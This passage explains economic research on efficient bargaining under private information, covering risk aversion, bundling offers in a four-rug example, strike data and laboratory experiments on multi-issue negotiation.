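The impossibility depends on how the parties value money. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

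### Negotiating over bundles

Parties can also avoid the problem by negotiating over several things at once. In another example from Jackson and colleagues, Alice has four rugs, and each of the four combinations of valuations applies to exactly one of them. Alice and Bob know this, so they know the possible gains add up to 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. But Alice doesn't know which rugs Bob values at 10, and Bob doesn't know which ones she values at 8.

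If they bargain over each rug separately, every equilibrium is inefficient. Alice would have to ask no more than 2 for each of the two rugs that are worthless to her to sell both immediately, because Bob values one of them at only 2. She does better by asking for more, selling him the one he values at 10, and lowering the price of the other later, but this delays a trade that should happen immediately.

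If Alice and Bob can make offers for whole bundles, every equilibrium is efficient. Alice can name one price for the two rugs that are worthless to her plus whichever of the other two Bob prefers. The three rugs are worth 8 to Alice and 22 to Bob, so at a price of 15 each gains 7. She doesn't need to know which of the other two he prefers, because he chooses it himself. When both know the total gain, they can bargain over how to divide it, and neither benefits from misrepresenting valuations in a way that makes the total smaller.

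Jackson and colleagues think this may help explain why negotiations with so much private information fail so rarely. They cite John Kennan's finding that strikes took up at most half a percent of US working days in any year between 1948 and 2005. With many independent issues, the parties can estimate the total gain well even if they know little about any single issue. But if they know the total only approximately, inefficient equilibria can return, supported by players changing their beliefs drastically after unexpected offers. To exclude these equilibria, Jackson and colleagues assume that players occasionally make small random mistakes. Their theorems concern players who are already in equilibrium, so they don't show how learners would come to negotiate this way.

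Laboratory experiments suggest that people can, to some extent, bargain efficiently without knowing how much the other side values each issue. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), bargainers who lacked this information often traded the efficient set of issues, and good agreements depended on being able to make deals on bundles of issues. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain from agreeing, but it could also backfire by encouraging bargainers to take greater risks.
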